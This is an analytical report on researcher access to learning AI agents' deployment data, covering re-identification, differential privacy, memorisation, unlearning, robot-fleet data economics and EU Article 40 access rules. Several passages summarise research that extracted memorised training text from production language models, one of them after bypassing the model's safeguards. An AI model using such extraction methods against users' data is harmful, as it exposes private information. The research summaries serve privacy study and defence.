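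Even so, six matches show that the release did not guarantee anonymity. Consent to publish an interview without a name does not cover an employer linking it to the participant. Anthropic could ask future participants about that risk directly, but it can do little for current participants because people who have already downloaded the transcripts can keep their copies.

### Why removing names fails

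In August 2006 AOL published the search queries of about 650,000 users, after replacing each user's name with a number. Two New York Times reporters identified one of them, a woman in Georgia, from her searches for services in her town and for people with her surname. Nearly twenty years later, OpenAI cited the episode in its legal dispute with the newspaper over ChatGPT logs.

AOL had kept the same number for all of a person's searches, over three months. A search for a gardener in a small town identifies nobody. The number let the reporters add up many such clues, and a rough calculation shows how quickly they accumulate. If N people might have written a text, and a fraction fᵢ of people share the i-th detail in it, the expected number who fit every detail is

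N × f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ

Suppose a service has 200 million users, and each session with its agent reveals one detail about the user that a tenth of all users share. After one session, 20 million people match. After eight sessions two people do, and after nine the expected number is 0.2, so the user is probably the only match. This assumes that the details are unrelated. Real details overlap (people in one town may share an employer), which slows the narrowing, but many are far rarer than one in ten, which speeds it up.

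This is why longitudinal data carry more risk than the same number of unconnected conversations. An agent's memory increases that risk, because a single page of notes may contain details that an attacker would otherwise have to collect from a hundred chats.

Agent traces contain further clues that a filter for names may overlook.

- A file path may contain a username or the name of a client, and the arrangement of folders can be distinctive even without either.
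- Code may match a public repository word for word. A few unusual lines can then lead to the project, and the project to its contributors.
- Tool results bring in other people's writing. An agent that sorts someone's email reads messages from hundreds of correspondents who never used the agent and never accepted its terms.
- Times and sequences of actions may match public events, such as the moment at which a developer published a change.

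Removing all of this would remove much of the record of what the agent did. A researcher can't judge whether an agent edited the right file if every file name is gone. Replacing each name with a consistent label, such as "file 12", keeps more of the meaning, but it also keeps the pattern that may identify the project.

The opinion piece *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* dismisses "anonymized data" as gibberish and argues that almost any large dataset can be traced back to individuals with a little work. That is fair for long personal texts but too sweeping for small sets of counts, since the Imperial College team that attacked the results of Anthropic's pilot identified nobody. The risk for OpenAI's sample lies in between, because the court's protective order restricted who could read it. The order makes attempts to identify users less likely, but the permitted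 readers still see any private facts the filter left in.

### Differential privacy

Counts can have a stronger protection, one that does not depend on guessing which details an attacker knows. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced differential privacy in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). The idea is to add randomness so that the published result would have been nearly as likely without any one person's data. Let M be the procedure that turns a dataset into a published result. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's records, and for any set of possible results S,

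Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε (epsilon) requires the two probabilities to be closer, which gives more privacy. At ε = 0, the result could not depend on the data at all.

Suppose a company wants to publish how many users corrected their agent's memory last week, and the true number is 412. An attacker knows what every user except one woman did, and that 411 of those users made a correction. The exact count would reveal that she did too. To prevent this, the company draws a random number from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, and adds it to the count, so it might publish 409. One person can change this count by at most 1, so the spread of the noise must be 1/ε. With ε = 0.5 the spread is 2, and the published figure lies within 6 of the true count 95% of the time.

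Readers still learn that about 400 people made corrections, but the attacker learns very little about whether the woman was one of them. With ε = 0.5, whether she made a correction can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. If the attacker initially thought there was a 50% chance that she had made one, the published figure can raise that estimate to 62% at most.

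Protection weakens with each repeated count, which matters for an agent that researchers want to follow every week. Under the simplest rule, the values of ε add up. Fifty-two weekly counts at 0.5 give a total of 26, and e^26, about 200 billion, is too large to be a useful limit. To keep the year's total at 0.5, the company would have to raise the noise scale for each count to 104, and the figures would often be wrong by a few hundred. Errors of that size would make a count of 412 useless, though they would barely affect a count of 400,000. More refined accounting needs less noise, but differential privacy still most obscures frequent counts of small groups, which are the data that studies of learning most need.

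The company must also decide what counts as one person's data. If it counts corrections instead of users, removing someone who made 30 corrections changes the total by 30. The company then needs to add 30 times as much noise or limit how many corrections it counts from each user.

The definition also rules out publishing a real transcript. A procedure that releases a woman's conversation prints her words if her data is in the dataset, but would have almost no chance of printing them otherwise, so no reasonable ε can satisfy the inequality. A company can release artificial conversations generated by a differentially private model, but these preserve common patterns and lose rare ones. *Urania* (2025), by researchers at Google, applies differential privacy to summaries of chatbot use, both when forming clusters and when choosing the keywords that describe them. A similar method could replace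 the minimum cluster sizes in Anthropic's system, though the summaries would lose some detail.

### What remains after deletion

When an agent learns from a user's data, the data can remain after the original record is deleted. For data stored in the agent's memory, the main problem is finding the copies. OpenAI has told ChatGPT users that deleting a chat does not delete memories saved from it, which they must remove separately. Copies are harder to trace after a process such as dreaming, which rewrites many sessions into one profile. If a note about someone's diet came from five chats and the user deletes one, the company has to decide whether to delete, keep or change the note. It can only do this well if the memory records which chats the note came from.

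A model's weights can contain text from its training data, although they hold no log entries. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of such passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some had appeared in only one training document. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT for about $200. Training the model to be a polite assistant had made the passages harder to extract but had not removed them.

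More recent models also memorise. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, extracted most of the first Harry Potter book from two commercial models without needing to bypass their safeguards, and nearly all of it from a third after doing so. A fourth yielded only about 4%. However, famous books appear many times in training data, so these results are weak evidence about whether a model would memorise a conversation that appeared only once. For a learning agent, the risk depends on how strongly individual users' data affects each update. Training a model on one person's chats for months, as in OpenClaw-RL, repeatedly exposes it to the same facts.

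Removing what a model has learned is called unlearning. The reliable way is to retrain the model without the person's data. Approximate methods adjust the finished model until it stops producing the unwanted material, but this may only hide the material. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested several approximate methods designed to also preserve a model's other skills. The treated models retained on average 21% of the knowledge that was meant to be removed. This rose to 83% after the models were compressed to a lower numerical precision, a routine step that makes models cheaper to run.

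For an agent like Cursor's Composer, even retraining cannot recreate the exact model that would have existed without a user's data. Suppose a user asks the company to remove data that entered the weights a month ago, and up to 144 updates may have followed. The company could return to the old checkpoint and repeat the updates without that user's data. But the later training data record other people's reactions to versions that had already learned from the user. Without that influence, the agent would have made some different suggestions and drawn different reactions, which nobody recorded. The company could remove the user's influence completely only by discarding everything learned since, or remove nearly all of it by replaying later data that the user had indirectly shaped.

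Sharing checkpoints with researchers may also expose what users said. *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2020) compared language models before and after an update and found that the differences revealed detailed information about the new training data. Researchers studying a learning agent want to make the same comparison. The difference may show only a general shift in behaviour if the update drew on millions of people, but an update based on 16 samples from three users may reveal what one of them said. Companies could reduce this risk by letting researchers query the checkpoints on company servers instead of releasing the weights, and by limiting the number and kind of queries.

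Developers can also apply differential privacy to training, by limiting how much any one example can change the weights and adding noise to each update. Google used this method for VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in 2025, and detected no memorised training text in its tests. The model performed about as well as ordinary models from around five years earlier. Its guarantee, with ε of at most 2, applied to single sequences of 1,024 tokens. Someone who has talked to an agent every day for a year supplies far more than one sequence, and the protection weakens as the number grows. A learning agent would need a guarantee for each user over the whole period, which would reduce accuracy further. The agent would also learn less from unusual users, who may be the ones it serves worst.

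### What users are told

Most people whose conversations train a commercial model have agreed to it by accepting a policy or leaving a setting unchanged. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to use customers' chats for training by default, and some kept them indefinitely. Chats can include health information and uploaded files. Four companies appeared to use children's chats as well. The policies often omitted information a reader would need to understand what happens to a conversation. Because the study examined documents, it shows what the companies reserved the right to do, but not how much of it they did.

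Permission to train and permission to study are also different. A company may train on a chat without anyone reading it, whereas an outside researcher given the raw text will read it. But a study that publishes only noisy counts may expose a user less than training does, because it leaves none of the user's words in a product that millions of people can query. A single setting such as "help improve the model" doesn't let users allow training but refuse study, or the reverse. In its own research on how people use ChatGPT, OpenAI avoided some of this difficulty by de-identifying about a million messages and not permitting anyone on the research team to read them.

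Withdrawal has limits that users may not expect. When Anthropic asked consumers in 2025 to choose whether their chats could train its models, it explained that people who later changed their minds could stop future use, but that their data would remain in models it had already trained and in training that had already started. This limit reflects what the technology allows. If an agent updates every few hours, a user has almost no time to reconsider before a conversation is used to update its weights.

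A usable consent notice for a learning agent would therefore have to separately cover the chat, the memories drawn from it and the weights trained on it, and give a deletion period for each. It would also have to mention that a court can suspend deletion. In early 2025, OpenAI's users had no warning that a dispute over newspaper articles would stop their chats from being deleted, and nobody had asked the people behind the 20 million conversations for their consent.

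## Robot makers and the commercial value of deployment data

Besides privacy, companies have a commercial reason to refuse researchers access to deployment data. The data help a company build the next version of its product and could help a competitor do the same. This reason is especially clear in robotics, where data are scarce. Developers of language models could start with text from the web, but someone has to run a robot to record how it moves and what happens when it touches something. Each robot in use therefore produces training data for the others while doing its job.

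### How a fleet learns

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes fleets of up to 96 robots that share one policy and train it on their combined records. This training raised the success rate on a phone-packaging task from 79.2% to 98.3%, reducing failures from 25 to 2 in 120 trials per policy. The trials used two robots that had supplied no training data. When every robot worked for the same length of time, larger fleets generally produced better policies.

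The policy learns by copying actions from successful runs. When a robot fails, software takes up to three seconds of its record from just before the end and searches successful runs by any robot for the most similar stretches. The policy then trains on the best matches, typically ten, more often than on other data, so one robot's success can correct another's mistake. The project was closer to a large experiment than to a fleet working for customers, because people taught the first version of the policy, labelled each run as a success or failure, and reset the scene afterwards.

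*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from the robot maker AGIBOT and its partners. Sixteen two-armed robots shared a policy for eight tasks, from restocking groceries to brewing tea, and its average success rate reached 95%. The training usually needed only a few hours of robot work. In both studies the developers tested their own methods, but the results help explain why a company with many robots would value its records.

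### Tong and Manea's model

Tong and Manea (2026), in *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries*, ask when competing firms would gain by pooling such data. Their model has two identical firms and two periods. In the first period, each firm buys K₁ machines, which work at a basic level of productivity. Data from their work then improve the technology. In the second period, each firm can add machines to reach a total of K₂, but cannot get rid of any.

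The learning curve η(N) gives the output of one machine after the technology has learned from N units of data. It always rises, but more and more slowly, and it has a ceiling. A firm that keeps its data to itself learns only from its own first-period machines, so N = K₁. If the firms pool their data, both learn from all the machines, so N = 2K₁ when their fleets are equal. At a fixed price r per unit of output, each firm's profit is

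π = r K₁ η(0) − (c₁/2) K₁² + δ [r K₂ η(N) − (c₂/2)(K₂ − K₁)²]

The constants c₁ and c₂ set how steeply the cost of buying machines rises, and δ discounts the second period.

At a fixed price, pooling data makes both firms' machines more productive, which raises their profits and leaves no one worse off. The firms still buy too few machines in the first period, since each ignores what its data are worth to the other. Pooling may even reduce early purchases. If the combined data bring the technology close to its ceiling, each firm can rely on the other's data and has little reason to produce more. If additional data would still improve the technology quickly, each firm has more reason to buy early.

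Tong and Manea then let the firms compete in one market, where the price P falls as their total output Q rises:

P = a − bQ

Here a is the price at which sales would stop, and b is how far the price falls for each extra unit sold. Pooled data now have a cost, because both firms produce more and push the price down. The model has a simple solution if both firms have fleets of fixed size K and buy no more machines. Pooling then raises their profits only if

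b < a / (2K [η(2K) + η(K)])

### A worked example

Let K = 1 stand for a fleet of 100 robots, and let the learning curve be η(N) = 2 − 1/2ᴺ. Productivity is 1 with no data, 1.5 with data from one fleet and 1.75 with data from both. If a = 13, the limit on b is 13 / (2 × 3.25) = 2.

Each firm's second-period profit, before discounting, is Kη(a − 2bKη). A firm that learns alone earns 1.5 × (13 − 3) = 15 when the price falls slowly (b = 1), and a firm in a pool earns 1.75 × (13 − 3.5) = 16.63. Pooling reduces profits when the price falls quickly (b = 2.4), because a firm that learns alone earns 1.5 × (13 − 7.2) = 8.70 and a firm in a pool earns 1.75 × (13 − 8.4) = 8.05.

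In the model, a pool forms only if both firms agree. A company that publishes its logs for researchers gets no data in return, and its competitors can read the logs too. Tong and Manea do not cover this case, but their equations extend to it easily. The publishing firm stays at a productivity of 1.5 while its rival rises to 1.75.

| Second-period profit | Price falls slowly (b = 1) | Price falls quickly (b = 2.4) |
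|---|---|---|
| Each firm, learning alone | 15.00 | 8.70 |
| Each firm, pooling | 16.63 | 8.05 |
| A firm that publishes its data | 14.63 | 7.80 |
| Its rival, which publishes nothing | 17.06 | 9.10 |

Publishing its data loses the firm money in both markets, even the one where both firms would earn more by pooling. In that market, the rival also earns more by taking the firm's data and sharing none of its own (17.06) than by joining a pool (16.63). Unless sharing is mutual, each firm does best to keep its data to itself.

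In the model, the firm loses profit only because its rival improves. If researchers study the records on the firm's own servers and pass none of them on, their access costs the firm nothing. A small leak would also cost little. If the rival could learn from only a tenth of the published data, the firm's profit in the first market would fall from 15 to 14.95. Competition is therefore a good reason not to put full logs on the web, but a much weaker reason to refuse researchers supervised access.

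### How far the model applies

Tong and Manea show that, for fixed fleets, pooling is profitable whenever the extra output raises the industry's total revenue, even if the relation between price and output is not a straight line. This happens when demand is elastic, meaning that a small price cut attracts many more sales. They also solved the full game by computer for three kinds of market. As the number of competitors grew, the gain from pooling rose slightly in an elastic market and shrank in a maturing one. In a market that could absorb little extra output, pooling caused a loss at every number of competitors they tried.

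They conclude that a general rule requiring firms to share data would be misplaced, and that it would be least likely to help with necessities, for which demand is usually inelastic. But the model's measure of welfare includes only the firms' profits, not the benefit to buyers. In the worked example with b = 2.4, pooling reduces the two firms' combined profit by 1.3 but lowers the price from 5.8 to 4.6. The buyers' surplus, the value they receive beyond what they pay, rises by 3.9. A government that counted this gain might favour sharing in the markets where firms resist it.

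Other assumptions also limit how well the model applies to real companies. It treats all firms as identical and every unit of data as equally useful, and nobody has measured η for an actual industry. It also assumes that the firms operate the machines and the maker is a passive supplier. In practice, the maker of a robot or a software agent often collects data from many customers, so one company already holds the pooled data. Tong and Manea suggest adding a maker that sets prices. Such a maker might sell its first machines cheaply to collect data, then charge more once the product has improved.

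### Laboratories that pooled their data

Robotics laboratories have shared their records far more freely. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) combined existing datasets from many groups and tested whether a robot could learn from the records of other kinds of robot. For *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), people in many places recorded new data with identical equipment. DeepMind (2023), the Google laboratory that contributed to *Open X-Embodiment*, issued its licence notice.

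| | Open X-Embodiment | DROID |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 34 laboratories, in a project of 21 institutions | 50 people at 13 institutions |
| Size | More than 1 million robot runs from 60 datasets | 76,000 successful runs (350 hours) and about 16,000 failed ones |
| Machines | 22 types of robot | 18 copies of one setup |
| Licence | CC-BY 4.0 for data, Apache 2.0 for software | CC-BY 4.0 |
| Main gain | 50% higher average success on five small datasets | 22 percentage points above the next best method on familiar tasks, 17 on altered ones |

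Open X-Embodiment's CC-BY 4.0 licence lets anyone use its data, including for commercial products, if they credit the source. Karl Pertsch, one of the project's organisers, says in Davison's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, published by IBM, that most current models for controlling robots use some of this data, including models that companies keep closed. These companies can use the data without contributing any of their own.

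Contributors with little data of their own gained the most from the pool. Google's robot already had a large dataset. A small model trained only on that dataset succeeded in 92% of trials, while the same model trained on the pooled data succeeded in 73%. A much larger model reached 91% with the pooled data, so Google gained nothing from the pool on skills its robot already had.

The large model gained new skills from the pooled data. O'Neill and colleagues tested it on the Google robot, using tasks that appeared only in Bridge, a dataset recorded with a different robot. It succeeded in 27.3% of trials when trained only on the Google robot's data and 75.8% when trained on the pooled data. Removing Bridge from the pool lowered the success rate to 42.8%, which suggests that much of the skill came from that dataset. This is good evidence that even a company with plenty of data can benefit from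 other people's, and it also shows how a competitor might acquire a skill from published logs.

DROID helps explain why data from customers' sites would be so valuable. Khazatsky and colleagues compared two training sets of 7,362 runs each, one from 20 places and the other sampled at random from all 564 places in the dataset. On tasks with unfamiliar objects or clutter, robots did better after training on the more varied set. A company with robots in hundreds of warehouses gets this variety in the course of business, whereas the DROID team spent a year moving robots between 52 buildings.

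The laboratories' position resembles the fixed-price version of Tong and Manea's model. The laboratories sell no competing products, so another group's progress does not reduce their income, and they gain credit when others use their data. Hao-Shu Fang, who released a large robot dataset, told Davison that no group or company could catch up with language models on its own. His team was later invited to join Open X-Embodiment, and data companies approached him about working together.

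### Robots at customers' sites

According to Pertsch, most of the Open X-Embodiment datasets came from controlled laboratories. DROID includes data from offices and homes, but people steered its robots by hand and usually moved to a new place after about 20 minutes. Its records contain the operators' demonstrations but no history of an agent that changed through use, so researchers can use them to train a learning agent but not to study how one develops.

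DROID also instructed collectors to stay out of the camera's view. A robot in a shop or a care home would record passers-by, the layout of the building and the goods on the shelves. The company that runs the site may object to publication even if the robot's maker does not.

Commercial collections are already much larger than the public ones. Davison reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, had collected more than 100,000 hours of robot data within a year. That is about 50 times the roughly 2,000 hours in Open X-Embodiment. Scale AI pays to collect these data, using both human operators and autonomous robots, so they are not records of customers' ordinary use either. Pertsch expects robot data to become much cheaper once robots earn money while they collect them. Only the companies that operate or supply those robots would benefit, and university laboratories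 could fall further behind.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) shows what a factory project may be willing to publish. The team released the measurements it used to compare human and robot working times, as well as its code, including the tools for collecting data and improving the robot. It withheld the model weights and training data, saying they were specific to its equipment and of little use without it. That explanation is reasonable for the weights but less convincing for the data, since O'Neill and colleagues found that records from one type of robot can be used to train another.

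Self-driving cars are a partial precedent. Since 2019 Waymo has published selected recordings from its vehicles under a licence that permits only non-commercial use. The company owns and operates the cars, so it did not need a business customer's permission to release the recordings.

### Why software companies guard traces

Software agents also learn from deployment. Cursor, for example, frequently retrains Composer. Competitors can use software agents' traces more easily than robot data, because text, code and tool calls do not depend on a particular robot arm or camera. Tencent's coding assistant started from a publicly available model, so a rival with the same 50,000 training examples could build something similar. Dash and colleagues trained a model to imitate ChatGPT's memory notes fairly well using data from only five ChatGPT users.

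Companies try to prevent such copying by contract. OpenAI's terms of use in 2025 prohibited customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms that year prohibited customers from using its services to train competing models without its approval. These terms bind the companies' customers, but someone who downloads a published trace may never have accepted them.

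Traces can also reveal how an agent works. A full trace includes the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and the order of its checks, all of which a competitor could copy without training anything. Anthropic's right to review its pilot partners' drafts for confidential information would presumably cover such details.

Business customers also have secrets. A coding agent reads unreleased software, and a purchasing agent sees prices and suppliers. In their 2025 terms, OpenAI and Anthropic promised not to train on business customers' content by default. That promise does not by itself rule out research, but showing a customer's records to outsiders would normally require the customer's permission. Anthropic left its Team and Enterprise customers out of the pilot. Outside researchers therefore see mostly consumer use, while companies are giving agents some of their most consequential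 work.

A business customer could still grant access to its own records. It knows which projects are secret, can tell its staff about the study and may want an independent check on a product it pays for. Researchers would see one organisation at a time and would still need the agent's maker to tell them when the model changed.

### When sharing could pay

Companies also have commercial reasons to share data, though the evidence for them varies. The Google robot's new skills are a measured benefit, but they came from receiving data, so a company that only publishes its logs would not gain in the same way. There is also some evidence that outside scrutiny improves products. After the Imperial College privacy test, Anthropic planned stronger protections for results like those of its pilot, but this is one case, and the improvement was to the research tool, not to Claude itself.

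The claim that access builds trust is plausible, especially for businesses deciding whether to give an agent sensitive work. But a serious study may find faults that deter customers. Showing that access benefits a company commercially would require comparing sales or renewals before and after such a study, or between similar companies that did and did not allow one.

Companies can reduce the commercial harm of sharing data by limiting what they release. Counts are the safest option commercially because a rival cannot train an agent to imitate failure rates, though they may still reveal weaknesses or plans. Companies could also release only failed runs, which are often what safety researchers most want to study and would give rivals fewer examples worth copying. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the system used failures to decide where to concentrate, but copied actions only from successes.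 This protection would be incomplete, because AGIBOT's method also learns from failed runs.

Delaying publication protects some kinds of information better than others. Plans and unreleased features lose their commercial value once the product is on sale, but traces may keep theirs for longer. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), an economic analysis, treats AI training data as an asset that does not depreciate. This assumption is too simple for Composer, whose training method needs reactions to its latest version, but it fits methods that copy good examples, such as Tencent's. A year's delay might therefore make an update history safe to publish, while a large set of successful traces would still be worth copying.

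Research-only licences, such as those for Waymo's data and Yahoo's click logs, allow more detailed work but are hard to enforce, because it is hard to prove that a competitor trained on a particular dataset, especially if the competitor never publishes its model. Letting researchers read the traces on the company's own servers, without taking copies, avoids most of this problem. The company has to pay for staff and computing, but its competitors learn only what the researchers publish.

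## Access under public rules, from European platform law to medical data networks

Companies have commercial as well as privacy reasons to refuse researchers data, so a few governments have tried to require access by law. The European Union has gone furthest, partly because earlier voluntary schemes had disappointed academics. The best known was Facebook's Social Science One.

### Social Science One

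Facebook announced the programme in April 2018, weeks after newspapers reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of its users. Gary King of Harvard University and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford University designed it to keep the company from influencing the findings. Charitable foundations paid for the research, the Social Science Research Council organised peer review of the proposals, and Facebook gave up any right to approve papers before publication.

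King and Persily expected the data to be ready in about two months, but it took 20. By August 2019 the foundations were threatening to withdraw. In February 2020 Facebook released counts of how often people had viewed, clicked and shared about 38 million web addresses. It broke the counts down by country, age and gender and, for Americans, by political leaning. It protected them with differential privacy, which blurred the figures for addresses that few people had seen.

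In September 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that these figures did not match a report Facebook had published on its most viewed content. Facebook then admitted that the figures omitted about half of its American users, those whose activity gave little sign of their politics. If 6% of the included half and 2% of the omitted half saw a false story, the true share would be 4%, but the data would show 6%. Researchers could not have detected such an error from the released counts without another set of figures to compare them with.

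The researchers were free to publish but not independent, because Facebook still decided what to release, when and in what form. Michael Wagner, the outside observer of a later project on Facebook and the 2020 American election, called this "independence by permission" in *Science* in 2023. He thought the research was sound but did not consider the project a model for others. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) also notes that voluntary schemes gave outsiders only limited opportunities for research.

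### How Article 40 works

The Digital Services Act is the European Union's main law on online platforms and search engines. Article 40 lets researchers study the largest of them, which the European Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The article, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, creates the status of vetted researcher, which a public authority grants for one project. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure.

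1. The researcher describes the project, the data it needs and the measures that will protect them.
2. The application goes through an online portal to the regulator in the researcher's own country or in the country where the company has its European base. The researcher's own regulator can only give an opinion. The regulator in the company's country decides.
3. Within 80 working days, that regulator either sends the company a formal request for the data or explains to the researcher why it will not. It can extend the deadline if it gives reasons.
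4. The request tells the company when access must begin and end, and how to provide it.
5. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, and the regulator has 15 days to answer. If the company still disagrees, it can ask for mediation or go to court.

Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must show that they can keep the data secure, that they need all the data they request, and that the project serves the purposes of the law. They must also promise to publish their results free of charge. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, points out that public authorities, not the platforms, vet these researchers. This avoids one weakness of Anthropic's pilot, in which the company chose its partners.

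The research has to concern a "systemic risk" in the European Union or a company's efforts to reduce one. The qualifying risks are the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public security, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being. A study of whether an assistant's memory makes lonely users more dependent on it would probably qualify, but a study of how often a coding agent's edits remain in the code probably would not, unless the researchers could connect bad code to a systemic risk.

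The regulator decides how researchers access the data. The company may have to transfer copies to them, or they may work in a secure environment run by the company or a third party. There they can analyse the data but not take them away. The operator must record who uses the environment and provide enough computing power for the project. Companies can restrict the researchers' analytical tools only if the regulator has agreed.

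A company can ask for changes to a data request only if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to meet the request's purpose. Under the regulation, commercial considerations may justify stricter conditions but not automatic refusal. This fits the economics of robot data, where supervised access cost a firm far less than publication. According to a law firm's guide on Mondaq, a company that thinks a researcher is entitled to nothing may have to appeal under Irish broadcasting law, within tight deadlines.

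### What the law could reach in a learning agent

The regulation gives examples of data that researchers can request. Its drafters had social networks and online shops in mind, but several examples have close equivalents in a learning agent.

| Data named in the regulation | Possible equivalent for a learning agent |
|---|---|
| What individual users saw and how they responded | Longitudinal data on requests, answers and reactions |
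| Data used to personalise recommendations | Agent memory |
| Results of A/B tests on new features | Comparisons between checkpoints |
| Changelogs of content moderation systems | Dated changes to what the agent refuses |

Article 40 gives researchers access to data but no power to run experiments, so they could ask for the results of a company's A/B test but could not make the company withhold an update from some users. The first ground for changing a request matters even more here, because a company may have overwritten an old checkpoint or never stored propensities. It can then truthfully reply that the data do not exist, and although the regulator can check that reply, it cannot recover the data.

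The procedure is also slow compared with how often some agents are updated. Eighty working days for the decision, 30 days for the company's objection and up to 65 working days for mediation add up to about 33 weeks. An agent updated every five hours would go through more than 1,000 checkpoints in that time. Applicants would therefore do better to ask for dated records covering a long period than for an agent's current version.

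### Is ChatGPT covered?

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the additional duties of the largest services apply to it by January 2027. Researchers could not use Article 40 of the Act to request ChatGPT data before then.

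It is not settled how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts and can also search the web, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report that only some of ChatGPT's users in the EU, 159.1 million people, use its search function. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. But OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and they think the chat function could count as one.

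If regulators take the narrow view, a researcher could request data on which websites ChatGPT cites but not on how it comforts someone in distress. A study of whether stored memories change which news sources it shows would be a promising first application under either view, because it concerns search, personalisation and harm to media pluralism, a risk that the law names.

The Commission's announcement mentions no agent product. The law covers platforms and search engines, and a coding agent such as Cursor's Composer is not obviously either. Most business agents would also have fewer than 45 million monthly users, even those that do serious work. ChatGPT's own agent functions might be covered as related systems, but this will remain unclear until a regulator or court decides.

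Article 40 contains a separate, quicker route to data on a service's public pages. Researchers do not need to work at a university to use it, and they apply directly to the company. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that handles most of the large platforms, tells applicants in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* to consider this route before they ask for private data. Public data would reveal little about ChatGPT, since people's chats with it are private, but the route has produced the only enforcement so far.

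In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* attributes €40 million of the fine to obstructing researchers. X had interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly, set low limits on data and prohibited researchers from collecting public posts themselves. Tech Policy Press' *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* describes a Berlin court's February 2026 ruling in favour of the non-profit Democracy Reporting International. The ruling confirmed that researchers can sue for access to public data in the country where they are based.

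The Commission accepted X's plans for improvement in July 2026. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, welcomes the plans but notes that few details have been published. A tracker of researchers' applications had recorded no case in which X granted direct access. The law can evidently punish a company that obstructs research, but researchers waited years for it to do so.

### The first applications

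Researchers could apply for access to private data from 29 October 2025. By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for social media data, and some concerned AI features. A Commission official quoted in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) said that no researcher had yet obtained access.

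By September, regulators had still not approved any application for private data, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS, which Bruns (2026) summarises in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, describes the group as only requesting data on AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above Google's search results. The group wanted to know how many people still visit other websites after a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study AI Overviews, but they appear to be mistaken.

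*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a rejected request for TikTok data to study paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Goanta, Iamnitchi and a colleague, working at two Dutch universities, wanted public posts that TikTok's research tools did not reliably supply, along with private data such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines. They applied as soon as the portal opened and heard in February 2026 that they had failed five of the seven conditions.

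The formal faults included sending proof of the researchers' full-time university posts in a language that the Irish regulator does not officially use. The substantive faults included too little justification for the data and periods requested, and too little detail about security. Goanta and Iamnitchi had followed the standards that had won them research grants. They concluded that applying under Article 40 is a legal procedure, and that a university's lawyers, data protection staff and security staff should help from the start.

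They also accept much of the blame. They applied before regulators had issued much guidance, and they warn that weak applications waste the time of regulators with few staff. This is fair, but it implies that the system favours universities with large legal departments. The requirements Weller lists also suggest this. Applicants need data management plans, privacy risk assessments and recognised security standards, and must apply separately for each platform. A study comparing how ChatGPT and Google's assistant use memory would need two applications even if the Commission designated both services.

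Applicants also have to guess what a company stores. The regulation requires companies to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller considers the existing ones superficial. She adds that much less is known about search engines' internal data than about social networks'. For a learning agent, a useful catalogue would at least show whether the company keeps old checkpoints, memory states and the reactions used in each update.

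### Duties to keep agents' logs

A right of access is of little use if companies discard the records. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to log events automatically. Their providers and the organisations using them must keep the logs for at least six months. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

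The AI Act also covers systems that keep learning. A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial change, unless its maker determined and documented the change in advance. That document could give investigators a baseline, since it would state how much the maker expected the system to change. However, academics, unlike public authorities, cannot demand the logs and documents. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also too short for a study that compares an agent with its behaviour a year earlier.

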